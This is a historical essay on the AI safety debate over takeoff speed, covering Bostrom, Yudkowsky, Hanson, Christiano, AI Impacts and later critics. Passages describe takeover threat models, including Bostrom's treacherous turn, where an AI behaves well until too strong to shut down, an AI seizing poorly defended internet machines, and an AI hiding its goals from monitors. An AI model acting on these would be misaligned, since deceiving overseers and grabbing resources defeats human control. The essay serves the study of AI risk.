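# How slow takeoff became a working assumption among AI safety researchers, 2018–2022

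## What takeoff means and what researchers assumed before 2018

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) defines AI alignment as the effort to build AI systems that act according to the values of a particular party, such as a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Many people in the field fear that a system far more capable than humans and pursuing the wrong goals could permanently end human control over the future.

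AI safety researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from limited economic and strategic importance to far exceeding human ability. In the best-known arguments for AI risk before about 2018, this period was very short and a single system pulled away from everyone else. By 2022, many safety researchers had instead adopted slow takeoff as a working assumption, which means they planned their work around it whether or not they were confident it was true. In a slow, or gradual, takeoff, weaker AI transforms the world before the most powerful AI exists, though the takeoff may still last only a few years. In a fast takeoff, the world looks fairly normal until shortly before one or more systems become overwhelmingly capable.

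### What "slow" can mean

People who argue about takeoff speed often mean different things by it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) catalogues the definitions in use. Barnett compiled it because he kept meeting people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff and, when pressed, meant something other than he had assumed. Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish how long the transition lasts, whether it breaks with the earlier trend, and whether one project gets far ahead of the rest.

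AI progress can follow a predictable trend and still leave the world little time to adapt. Suppose that the share of paid work AI can do has doubled every two months for several years and reaches 1.5% one January. After six more doublings, it would reach 96% the following January. Anyone who had plotted the curve could have predicted this rise, but the world would still have had only twelve months to adapt to it.

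Barnett quotes Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, who defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. Its size is the number of years the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate. If chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one gained 500 overnight, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. It could happen while the programs were still weak, with decades of ordinary progress to follow. Applying the definition takes some judgement about which trend to extend. Barnett points out that someone extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have missed the industrial revolution.

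In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, classified takeoffs only by how long they take. He measured the time from when a machine reaches roughly human-level general intelligence to "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. In his terms, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

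These labels can confuse readers of later work, because two people could agree on every date and still disagree on which label applies. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano would later call a takeoff slow if world output doubled over a full four-year interval before it first doubled within one year. A takeoff that meets this test can be over in a few years, which makes it moderate on Bostrom's scale. Christiano's test also concerns how much AI has already sped up the economy, whereas Bostrom timed the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff could in principle pass Christiano's test and then go from human level to superintelligence in a week.

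### Hanson against Yudkowsky, 2008

The idea behind fast takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build an even better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This mechanism is now usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does the research that makes the next AI more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built his early work on it. Burden and colleagues describe his "default scenario" from this period, in which an AI rapidly becomes superintelligent and has, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world.

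In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson challenged Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange and takes its title from "foom", their word for the intelligence explosion. Hanson opened with the case of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the world the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team seemed a likely candidate if self-improving tools could ever carry a small group past everyone else, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the process that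 produced them.

Hanson then tried to quantify the disagreement. He saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. Yudkowsky sounded surer than that in his own posts, where he declined to predict the exact path of a takeoff but stood by the general forecast that it would be explosive.

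Yudkowsky's main argument was about what happens when an AI improves itself. The total interest paid on a bond grows linearly (y = m × t) if the owner spends the interest, but exponentially (dy/dt = m × y) if the owner reinvests it, because growth then depends on what has already accumulated. Humans have improved technology for thousands of years with brains that have stayed much the same, whereas an AI that rewrites its own algorithms would also improve the thing doing the improving. Yudkowsky expected this process either to peter out, because each improvement yielded too little further improvement, or to explode. A smooth, gentle rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength all the way up, and he thought a system was very unlikely to pass through this "soft-takeoff keyhole".

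Yudkowsky had other reasons for expecting a jump, some of which didn't depend on recursive self-improvement. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA and have broadly similar brain anatomy, which he took as weak evidence of a threshold beyond which a mind becomes far more powerful. Another reason was overhang, an unused stock of hardware, data or ability that could suddenly become usable once one missing piece was found. Computer chips already ran at billions of cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky reasoned that if theory was what held AI back, getting the theory right could suddenly allow high-grade thought to run at computer speed. An AI improving itself too slowly to matter might also seize poorly defended machines on the internet, or rent more, and the extra hardware could tip it into rapid growth.

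Hanson's alternative, in Yudkowsky's summary, was a large and varied population of AIs, each good at its own work, trading knowledge and skills with one another and with human firms. The whole economy would speed up together, rather than a single system speeding up alone. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking a straw man, but he objected that AI systems with different architectures could not easily exchange what they had learned, so improvements would tend to stay with whichever system made them. He allowed that programmers might improve an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, though he thought this less likely and said it would count somewhat against his view. His analysis ruled out a mind that kept improving smoothly well past human level without ever gaining the insight to redesign itself.

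Much of the dispute was about method. Hanson relied on concepts that economists had already used to study many cases of growth and innovation, and he complained that Yudkowsky's concepts had not been tested this way. He argued that people should test new theories on nearby questions before applying them to distant ones. Yudkowsky thought that a self-redesigning mind differed too much from farming or industry for anyone to learn much about it from their growth rates. Neither could settle the dispute with the evidence available in 2008, when no AI came close to general human ability.

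Hanson rejected the idea that a single AI project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but he did not rule out rapid change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), by Scott Alexander, who followed the debate at the time, describes Hanson's position as gradual, with technologies building on each other over decades or centuries. But Barnett points to Hanson's own growth model, in which machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months.

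### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn the dispute into a question that might one day be answered: how much further improvement does an AI get from the intellectual work it puts into improving itself? He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Because a small fraction of the neutrons were released late, the reaction doubled only about every two minutes, which was slow enough for the physicists to control. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same ratio on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

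Yudkowsky sketched three cases for AI. If returns are poor, the process fizzles out. If returns are just high enough to sustain growth, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. If returns are high and quick, there is an explosion, which is the case Yudkowsky defended. He also said that nobody understood thinking machines as well as Fermi had understood uranium. MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013) presented the question as one of the open problems in the institute's research programme.

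Bostrom brought the argument to a much wider public the next year. He wrote the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to grow once a system neared human level, first because money and researchers would pour in, and later because the system would do more of the work. Most of the effort would come from the system itself after a point he called the crossover. He thought recalcitrance might fall, because a program that had just learned to read with understanding could absorb whole libraries in weeks, and its owners could buy more computers to run it on.

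In one of Bostrom's examples, outside effort is a constant c, and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence I. While humans do all the work, dI/dt = c × I, and Bostrom chose c so that intelligence doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, the system contributes as much effort as everyone else, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I) × I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times more capable. The result depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance, and Bostrom offered the model only as an illustration. He said he could not exclude a slow takeoff, but he judged a fast or moderate one more likely.

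Speed mattered to Bostrom because a fast takeoff might give one project or system a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world. He looked at six twentieth-century technologies, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, and found gaps of between one month and five years between the leading superpower and its rival. A takeoff lasting days would be shorter than most such gaps, so the leader could finish before anyone else had started. Even a year-long takeoff might give the leader a decisive advantage. If one project has a six-month lead, and each project needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, the leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

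The other part of Bostrom's case was the treacherous turn. An AI with bad goals has reason to behave well while its makers can still shut it down, and to stop once it is too strong for them to resist. Good test results would then prove little. Although the book is closely associated with sudden takeoff, Bostrom's story illustrating this turn begins with years or decades of gradual progress. Driverless trucks and military drones cause accidents, then improve, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. The sudden change comes only after they have gained this false confidence.

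### Doubters before 2018

In October 2014, Grace, whose definition of discontinuity would later become standard, was running an online reading group on Bostrom's book. In *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), she set out the takeoff argument in ten steps and wrote that she did not think it held. The step she found most controversial was that rapid improvement before the crossover would either be explosive itself or mean that the crossover was close. She asked readers to imagine that Google made its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05% of its labour, and the next improvement would come hardly any sooner. To get a strong feedback loop, a project would have to produce most of its own inputs, and few organisations come close to doing so.

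She also tested the idea that a rush of money speeds up research. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around the early 1980s, but the measures of progress she found responded surprisingly little, and some were almost straight lines. She had chosen this single example for convenience and had not looked into it further. A commenter on the post challenged the overhang argument. The commenter saw no reason why an AI would reach human level without having already read most of the internet, and thought that if more cheap hardware helped, the builders would presumably have bought it earlier. On this view, the easy gains that were supposed to drive a sudden jump would be used up before it began.

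By the time of Grace's post, people had already compiled lists of criticisms of fast takeoff. Hanson had reviewed Bostrom's book and objected again to the idea of a runaway project, and the writer Kevin Kelly had argued that faster thinking would soon be limited by slower processes elsewhere. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had long forecast smooth exponential progress towards a "singularity" in 2045, though he was far more hopeful than Yudkowsky or Bostrom that humans would keep control. Prominent writers set the terms of the debate, and their books and posts are not enough to tell how many researchers quietly disagreed, but views were not unanimous before the later shift.

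Hanson had expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, copies of human brains running on computers, but by the late 2010s machine learning had advanced much faster than brain copying. Alexander thought this made Hanson's position less relevant than it had been in 2008. By his account, Christiano took over from Hanson in arguing for gradual takeoff, though Christiano still thought a fast takeoff had about a one-in-three chance.

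## The case for gradual takeoff made in February 2018

On 24 February 2018, Christiano and Grace each published a response to the arguments for fast takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a gradual transition was more likely. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) announced a collection of the reasons people had given for expecting a jump, compiled at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. She was disappointed that the debate had changed so few minds, and she thought much of the evidence existed only in private conversations. She noted that Christiano had had "basically the same idea at the same time".

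Christiano felt he didn't really understand the case for fast takeoff, and he asked its supporters to explain where their intuitions came from and why anyone should trust them.

### The argument of "Takeoff speeds"

Christiano thought the main disagreement was about the years before superintelligence, rather than about what a superintelligent AI could do. In the fast-takeoff picture, as he described it, weaker AI might have significant effects, but they would be negligible compared with those of superintelligence. World economic growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between. Christiano expected weaker AI to have radically changed the world before superintelligence arrived. If superintelligence arrives on the same date in both pictures, AI starts to transform the world sooner in a slow takeoff.

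He argues that before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that this earlier AI would already transform the world because it would bring economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If both claims hold, the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already radically changed.

The first step applies the general claim that a slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to work out than the invention itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will produce it first. Christiano thought this pattern had a great historical track record, although *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that he gave no specific technologies as examples. The second step rests on the judgement that a slightly less capable AI would have only slightly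 less impact. This step had no track record, because nobody had yet seen an AI just short of extreme intelligence. Yudkowsky later aimed his main criticism at this judgement.

Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the historical pattern and examined them in a separate post, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*. By his rough figures, the break was less sharp in cost than in destructive power. During the Second World War, a nuclear bomb cost about as much to make as conventional explosives of the same power. Even including the Manhattan Project, the wartime bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing. By 1950, nuclear bombs were about ten times cheaper. He guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was a decisive strategic advantage. Several readers disagreed, arguing that the United States had few bombs and that its bombers were easy to shoot down.

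Christiano also thought physics gave people good reason to expect this exception. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between, and it is hard to make a bomb cheaper by making it weaker or less reliable, so a slightly worse version was never much of an option. He said he would be fairly persuaded of fast takeoff by an equally good argument about AI, but he hadn't found one.

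Christiano expected that in a slow takeoff, it would become obvious that AI was going to transform the world well before it could kill everyone. This would give researchers some time to try different approaches to safety and policymakers some time to respond. But he expected all this to happen within a few years, in a world changing very quickly, and he warned that people could easily fail if they hadn't prepared in advance.

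### The doubling test

Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, growing about 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even a slow takeoff, by this definition, would therefore involve growth far faster than today's.

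In a later comment on the forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano used a simple model to show what the test requires. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for human work, so that world output is just AI output plus everything else. Let everything else grow by 3% a year, and let AI output multiply by g each year. At the start of the first year in which world output doubles, set non-AI output to 1 and call AI output a. After a year, the total must be twice what it was:

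1.03 + g × a = 2 × (1 + a), which gives a = 0.97 ÷ (g − 2)

If AI output triples every year, a is 0.97, so AI already accounts for almost half of the world output of 1.97 when the doubling year begins. Four years earlier, non-AI output was 1 ÷ 1.03⁴, or 0.89, and AI output was 0.97 ÷ 3⁴, or 0.01, for a total of 0.90. World output grew about 2.2-fold in the four years before the doubling year, so the takeoff is slow.

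If AI output grows tenfold every year, a is only 0.12. The total grows about 1.26-fold, from 0.89 to 1.12, over the four years before the doubling year. That is far short of a doubling, so the takeoff is fast.

| Growth in world output | AI output triples yearly | AI output grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Year 2 | 10% | 3% |
| Year 3 | 23% | 4% |
| Year 4 | 52% | 14% |
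| Years 1–4 together | about 2.2-fold | about 1.26-fold |
| Year 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Result of the test | slow takeoff | fast takeoff |

In this model, AI growth of about 3.2-fold a year separates slow takeoff from fast. Even the slow case leaves little time, since annual economic growth rises from 6% to 100% in four years. In the fast case, economic statistics would show almost nothing unusual until the year before the economy doubles.

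In the real economy, people and AI working together may produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone, which would raise output earlier and make the takeoff slower. Whether a takeoff counts as slow also depends on how much economists value AI research relative to other intellectual work. Christiano thought some reasonable measures of output might show a slow takeoff while others showed a fast one. By the time of this comment, he had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, but almost all of it was on cases close to the line between slow and fast.

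The post he was commenting on raised a different difficulty. AI could improve gradually for years without having a major effect on the economy until just before it became transformative. Under Christiano's test, this would count as a fast takeoff, even though anyone following the technology would have had plenty of warning.

On a later AI Impacts page, Daniel Kokotajlo looked for the same pattern of doublings in the past. He considered the 300 years after 1300, when world output doubled even though it hadn't doubled over the previous 1,200 years. He didn't count this as a true exception, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. World output shrank between 1100 and 1300, so the later growth was partly a recovery.

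### Replies to the arguments for fast takeoff

Much of "Takeoff speeds" consists of reasons to expect a jump, each with a short reply. Yudkowsky went through the replies in a later discussion and found almost none of them convincing (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano thought the best argument against his view was Yudkowsky's old comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution took only a few million years to get from their common ancestor to us. Scott Alexander later calculated that seven million years out of the 500 million since the Cambrian period corresponds to about one year of the history of AI since 1955. He called the comparison very forced, but if AI did go from chimpanzee level to human level in a year, and chimpanzee-level AI was of little use to anyone, there would be no time for a four-year doubling of world output.

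Christiano replied that evolution selects for the reproductive success of individual animals, not for scientific ability. He argued that humans dominate the planet because groups of people accumulate knowledge over generations, but an individual who is slightly better at passing on knowledge barely benefits from it. Evolution also doesn't favour skills because they will matter to distant descendants. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years, and progress could be very fast once evolution began to favour them.

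AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start, so they have every reason to make a simple change straight away if it would make their AI much more useful. An AI at the stage corresponding to a chimpanzee would then look nothing like a chimpanzee. Christiano thought such a system would almost certainly give its owner a decisive strategic advantage if it appeared in the world of 2018. Alexander compared evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit would have opened one long before.

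Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, later named this the "changing selection pressures" argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and described it as influential. The argument's account of natural selection rests on established biology. But nobody has bred chimpanzees for their ability to accumulate culture, so the idea that a few simple changes would have been enough is conjecture. The claim that AI developers won't overlook an equally simple improvement is a prediction.

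The reply is weaker for differences among people. One reader asked about John von Neumann, who was far better at mathematics than the average person even though his brain was roughly the same size. Christiano agreed that evolution had come closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees, so he couldn't dismiss this gap as easily.

Christiano accepted that AI would speed up AI research and that this recursive self-improvement could lead to runaway growth. He argued that this didn't imply a sudden jump, because AI that was mediocre at improving AI would come before AI that was great at it. In the 2021 discussion, he imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again after six months, and again after three more. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into the year after the first, so people would see the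 process begin but have little time to react.

This reply applies his general argument to a particular case and does not measure how much improvements in AI speed up research. It also assumes that the mediocre stage would last long enough to matter. Yudkowsky returned to his nuclear reactor example and objected that feedback loops can behave very differently on either side of a narrow threshold.

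Some people expected researchers to one day find a "secret sauce" that would turn weak AI into powerful AI. Christiano replied that such breakthroughs didn't seem common in the history of technology, and that earlier AI applications, which he considered the closest comparison, had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked believers in fast takeoff for the historical examples they found most convincing. This reply depends more directly on evidence than his others do, and a good survey of past inventions could support or undermine it.

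**Thresholds.** A system might also become far more powerful once it was general enough to learn anything a person could learn. Christiano argued that if generality is very valuable, developers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it early, so the first general systems will be weak. He therefore rejected the picture of an early AI as a person with a handicap that gradually shrinks until it disappears and the AI crosses the threshold. He thought people could already build a general system in 2018, though it would be very slow. He left out the argument for this claim, saying that it was too complicated to include and that his case probably didn't depend on it.

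He was less sure about the argument that understanding might suddenly "click", taking an AI from grasping very little to grasping almost everything. He wrote that he didn't yet understand the argument and couldn't tell whether it had any merit.

The overhang argument for fast takeoff is that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first powerful system could immediately run a great many copies. Christiano replied that a slightly worse system would come first here too. If it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone else spending half as much on an AI that could "merely radically transform the world" and making enormous profits for six months. A rival could also have spent less on an earlier system and used its military advantage to seize the later one.

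This economic argument depends on several companies or governments having the money and knowledge to compete. Christiano expected people to see powerful AI coming and invest heavily in it. The argument also depends on half the spending producing a large share of the impact, which is the second step of his main argument. He offered both as reasonable expectations about an industry that didn't yet exist on that scale.

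Christiano didn't think these weak arguments for fast takeoff added up to a strong one, because he considered each of them perfectly consistent with continuous and accelerating growth. But a fact can be consistent with two theories and still be more likely under one of them. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is easier to explain if intelligence has sharp thresholds, so it should count at least a little in favour of fast takeoff.

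### How AI Impacts looked for discontinuities

The collection Grace announced, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, is about the chance of a sharp break from past progress near the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. AI Impacts cared about this because such a break would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Grace thought someone could take over the world without one, but that this was less likely.

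The project used Grace's measure, which expresses the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its example was a 2007 jump in chess programs' ratings, equal to a little over five years of progress. The project first estimated how often technologies jump in general, then considered whether AGI might be different.

Jumps of more than about ten years' progress seemed to be rare. AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, though it hadn't finished looking. The cases it had documented included nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes. Of these, it thought only nuclear weapons were arguably very important.

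This base rate depends on what AI Impacts counted. It looked only at natural measures of things people wanted to improve, which excluded contrived measures, such as the distance people travel per dollar on one brand of scooter, and measures nobody cares about, such as the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns. It also excluded cases where something went from zero to one, since every new product does this on its first day. These exclusions are sensible but involve judgement. AI Impacts also didn't report how many trends it had checked to find its five cases, so "rare" was an impression, not a calculated frequency.

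The project then reviewed eleven arguments that AGI would be an exception. It gave counterarguments and a verdict for each, and usually noted what would change that verdict. Its answer to the chimpanzee argument was close to Christiano's, but it added that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways of sharing innovations. If so, the comparison is weaker evidence about what a single smarter machine could do.

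AI Impacts responded to the argument from recursive self-improvement by pointing out that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate the world. It knew of no strong reason to think AI would be different, although it suspected that somebody had proposed one. The argument would be strong if quantitative models predicted very fast growth from the relationships observed so far.

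AI Impacts was more dismissive of the argument that AGI would bring a jump because software is easy to copy. A company that writes a better audio player can copy it onto millions of machines, but those machines already have audio players that are only slightly worse. Copying can make an existing jump bigger, but AI Impacts didn't see how it could create one.

The argument that progress could jump at a threshold was harder to dismiss. A boat that improves steadily will one day be good enough to reach the next island, and its value may then jump. AI Impacts answered with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. Bullet speed might therefore jump without any jump in value for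 money. The project didn't know how well the evidence supported this theory, but nuclear weapons seemed to fit it. Their explosive power per unit of weight jumped, but their cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump, which agrees with Christiano's figures.

The page had almost no evidence about recent AI. People had told AI Impacts that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games by playing against itself, was a discontinuity, but the project hadn't investigated this or looked closely at other AI progress. It said it would consider jumps around AGI more likely if AlphaZero turned out to be a large jump on a measure that people had already been working to improve.

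### How the two cases fit together

Christiano argued that jumps in technological progress should be rare because many people compete to make useful things, so someone usually sells a slightly worse version first. AI Impacts had begun to check historical cases to see whether jumps were in fact rare. The cases gave his argument some support, though they covered technology in general and had little to do with machine intelligence.

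The two publications don't count as independent confirmation of each other, because they covered many of the same arguments and often gave the same answers. Both also assumed that progress is normally smooth and left it to proponents of fast takeoff to show why AI would be different. Yudkowsky's most general complaint in 2021 was that Christiano had never properly defended this assumption. The nearest thing to a defence was the base rate from AI Impacts, which was unfinished.

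Christiano's test and the evidence on discontinuities also measure different things. If AI output grew tenfold every year, the trend would be steady, but takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test. Evidence that discontinuities are rare therefore counts against the most abrupt scenarios, but it doesn't show that a four-year doubling of world output will come before a one-year doubling.

AI Impacts said that no argument it had seen raised the likelihood of a large jump above the very low base rate, but it called the matter "an open question" because many people who had thought about it disagreed. Grace wrote that she was probably missing something, because so many thoughtful people saw a substantial chance of a sudden local takeoff, and she invited them to send in their arguments.

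## Objections, refinements and historical evidence, 2018–2020

In April 2019, fourteen months after Christiano and Grace published their arguments, a user called SoerenMind asked whether anybody had rebutted them on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. In the post, *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* (2019), SoerenMind wrote that the longer nobody responded, the less reason there was to defer to people who still expected a fast takeoff.

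### The missing rebuttal

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the institute's researchers, the best-known supporters of fast takeoff, hadn't had time to write a full response. He warned readers not to take the lack of one as agreement with Christiano. A commenter copied in short reactions that Bensinger had posted in 2018. Yudkowsky thought Grace had greatly improved the debate, but he couldn't see why it mattered that evolution wasn't aiming at scientific ability, given how quickly that ability had improved in early humans.

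Nate Soares, MIRI's director, thought that people who used the word "discontinuity" usually misunderstood his position. He expected different teams to build AI in different ways, and some of the new systems to learn far faster than any earlier system. He pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaZero had no sudden break in its own learning curve. But its makers had redesigned an older Go program rather than just training it more, and the new version learned much faster. He thought a future system might overtake all human knowledge in an afternoon, soon after its makers got it working. Grace replied that she had always used "discontinuity" to mean the gap between one system and the one before it. By that measure, Soares was predicting an enormous discontinuity, so their disagreement wasn't only about words.

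Lukas Gloor, who said he wasn't a confident supporter of fast takeoff, gave the longest answer. He doubted that copies of his twelve-year-old self would produce anything useful if given a thousand years to read the whole internet, but thought copies of his nineteen-year-old self might. He saw no guarantee that the change between those ages was gradual, since a mind might need to reach some threshold of judgement before it could tell good ideas from bad ones and learn efficiently. Gloor offered this only as an intuition, and nobody could test it.

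He also argued that a project with a two-month lead might dominate its rivals even without a threshold or a break in the trend. If AI ability rises smoothly but very steeply around human level, and developers release a new system every two months, each release could be far ahead of the last.

A reading group that had discussed "Takeoff speeds" added an objection about secrecy. Christiano assumed that someone would profit from a slightly worse AI before the best one existed. But a developer that sells the worse version also shows its rivals what is possible, so it might prefer to wait.

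One commenter said they basically accepted the arguments for continuous takeoff but had not fully updated towards them, because many people still believed in a fast one. Most of their work nevertheless took continuous takeoff as a premise, because they had no model of their own that predicted anything else. It was therefore a working assumption, and it rested partly on the lack of a reply to those arguments. The lack of a reply was weak evidence, because MIRI had said that it disagreed and was busy. The delay showed at most that its researchers had no short and decisive answer ready.

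### Whether a gradual takeoff could still have one winner

Many people took the case against sudden jumps to mean that no single project could take over the world. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) disputed this, and Kokotajlo restated the argument more carefully in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). For much of history, a thirty-year lead in technology probably wasn't enough for one power to dominate the rest, but it probably was during and after the industrial revolution. Kokotajlo conjectured that the lead a project needs shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If AI transforms the world ten to a hundred times faster than industry did, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough, and technology companies fairly often have leads of that size.

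The weak step was the claim that a company could keep such a lead throughout the takeoff. Kokotajlo realised that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 300 ideas its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 a year, the company is three years ahead. If research everywhere then speeds up and the rival starts gaining 1,000 a year, those 300 ideas give the company a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 ideas that its rival lacks.

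If the leader made all its own discoveries and kept them secret, its lead in time would stay the same. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating up a slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, its lead in time shrinks quickly, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. Because widely shared progress makes it harder for anyone to stay far ahead, he concluded that his original argument, once corrected, came close to showing the opposite of what he had intended.

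This still left some ways for one project to win. Kokotajlo thought a company might win if it was doing about 30% of the relevant research when the takeoff began. He also agreed with a reader that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research, which would make secrets easier to keep. Christiano had accepted that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying.

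Barnett, who would publish his catalogue of takeoff definitions the following year, made a related point in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019). European countries conquered much of the world with rifles, even though rifles had, as far as he could tell, improved gradually over the decades. He preferred the word "continuous" to "slow" because continuous progress can be quick. For example, in 2014 researchers used generative adversarial networks, a kind of image generator, to produce crude black-and-white faces. By late 2018 the faces were almost photorealistic, although each paper had improved only a little on the one before.

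Barnett also noticed that by 2019, many of the people who rejected a sudden takeoff no longer sided with Hanson or expected brain emulations to come first.

The most important part of Barnett's post for research plans was about the treacherous turn. If an AI could leap far ahead of everyone, its makers would have to get its values right the first time. In a continuous takeoff, they could use AI monitors almost as capable as the systems being watched to find those that pursued the wrong goals, and then shut them down. Barnett expected failures to look more like a bad product launch than a sudden conquest. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on problems that people couldn't fix as they came up. His conclusion depends on failures being visible, but an AI only slightly more capable than its monitors might still hide its goals well enough to fool them.

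### The chimpanzee argument reopened

Ngo thought Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee argument had received too little scrutiny. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he split the reply into two claims. He gave a probability of roughly 50% that simple changes exist that would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and roughly 30% that people continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AI systems.

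Ngo considered three possible reasons why chimpanzees have so little culture. He gave a 45% probability to Christiano's explanation, that evolution did not select for it directly. He gave 40% to the possibility that culture isn't much use until an animal is already clever and sociable, and 15% to cultural skills being too complex for chimpanzees to acquire.

He based the 40% partly on research into how accurately animals and people copy skills. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the expected number of learners before the chain breaks is:

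1 ÷ (1 − p)

A small improvement in how accurately people copy skills can make culture far more valuable. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through about ten learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through twenty, and at 99%, a hundred. AI might reach a similar point, where a small improvement has a large effect. A reader replied that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the total number of skills a group can preserve might still grow smoothly. Ngo agreed that the argument wasn't conclusive.

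Ngo's doubts about AI developers began with the history of the field, which neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. He thought such an oversight could matter more in AI than in the technologies AI Impacts had studied. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so if a new insight makes each unit of it more useful, finding the insight late produces a bigger jump. Developers also understand little of what goes on inside a neural network, which makes it easier to miss something important. And they may train systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that useful skills follow, which would mean selecting for something other than usefulness, much as evolution did.

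In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that evolution had overlooked culture because it was never selecting for it, not because it was clumsy. He expected people to select for intelligence in AI. He compared himself to a physics student who later picks up abstract algebra very quickly. The student's ability at algebra jumps only because he had been studying something else. Ngo thought he and Shah were describing the same facts in different ways.

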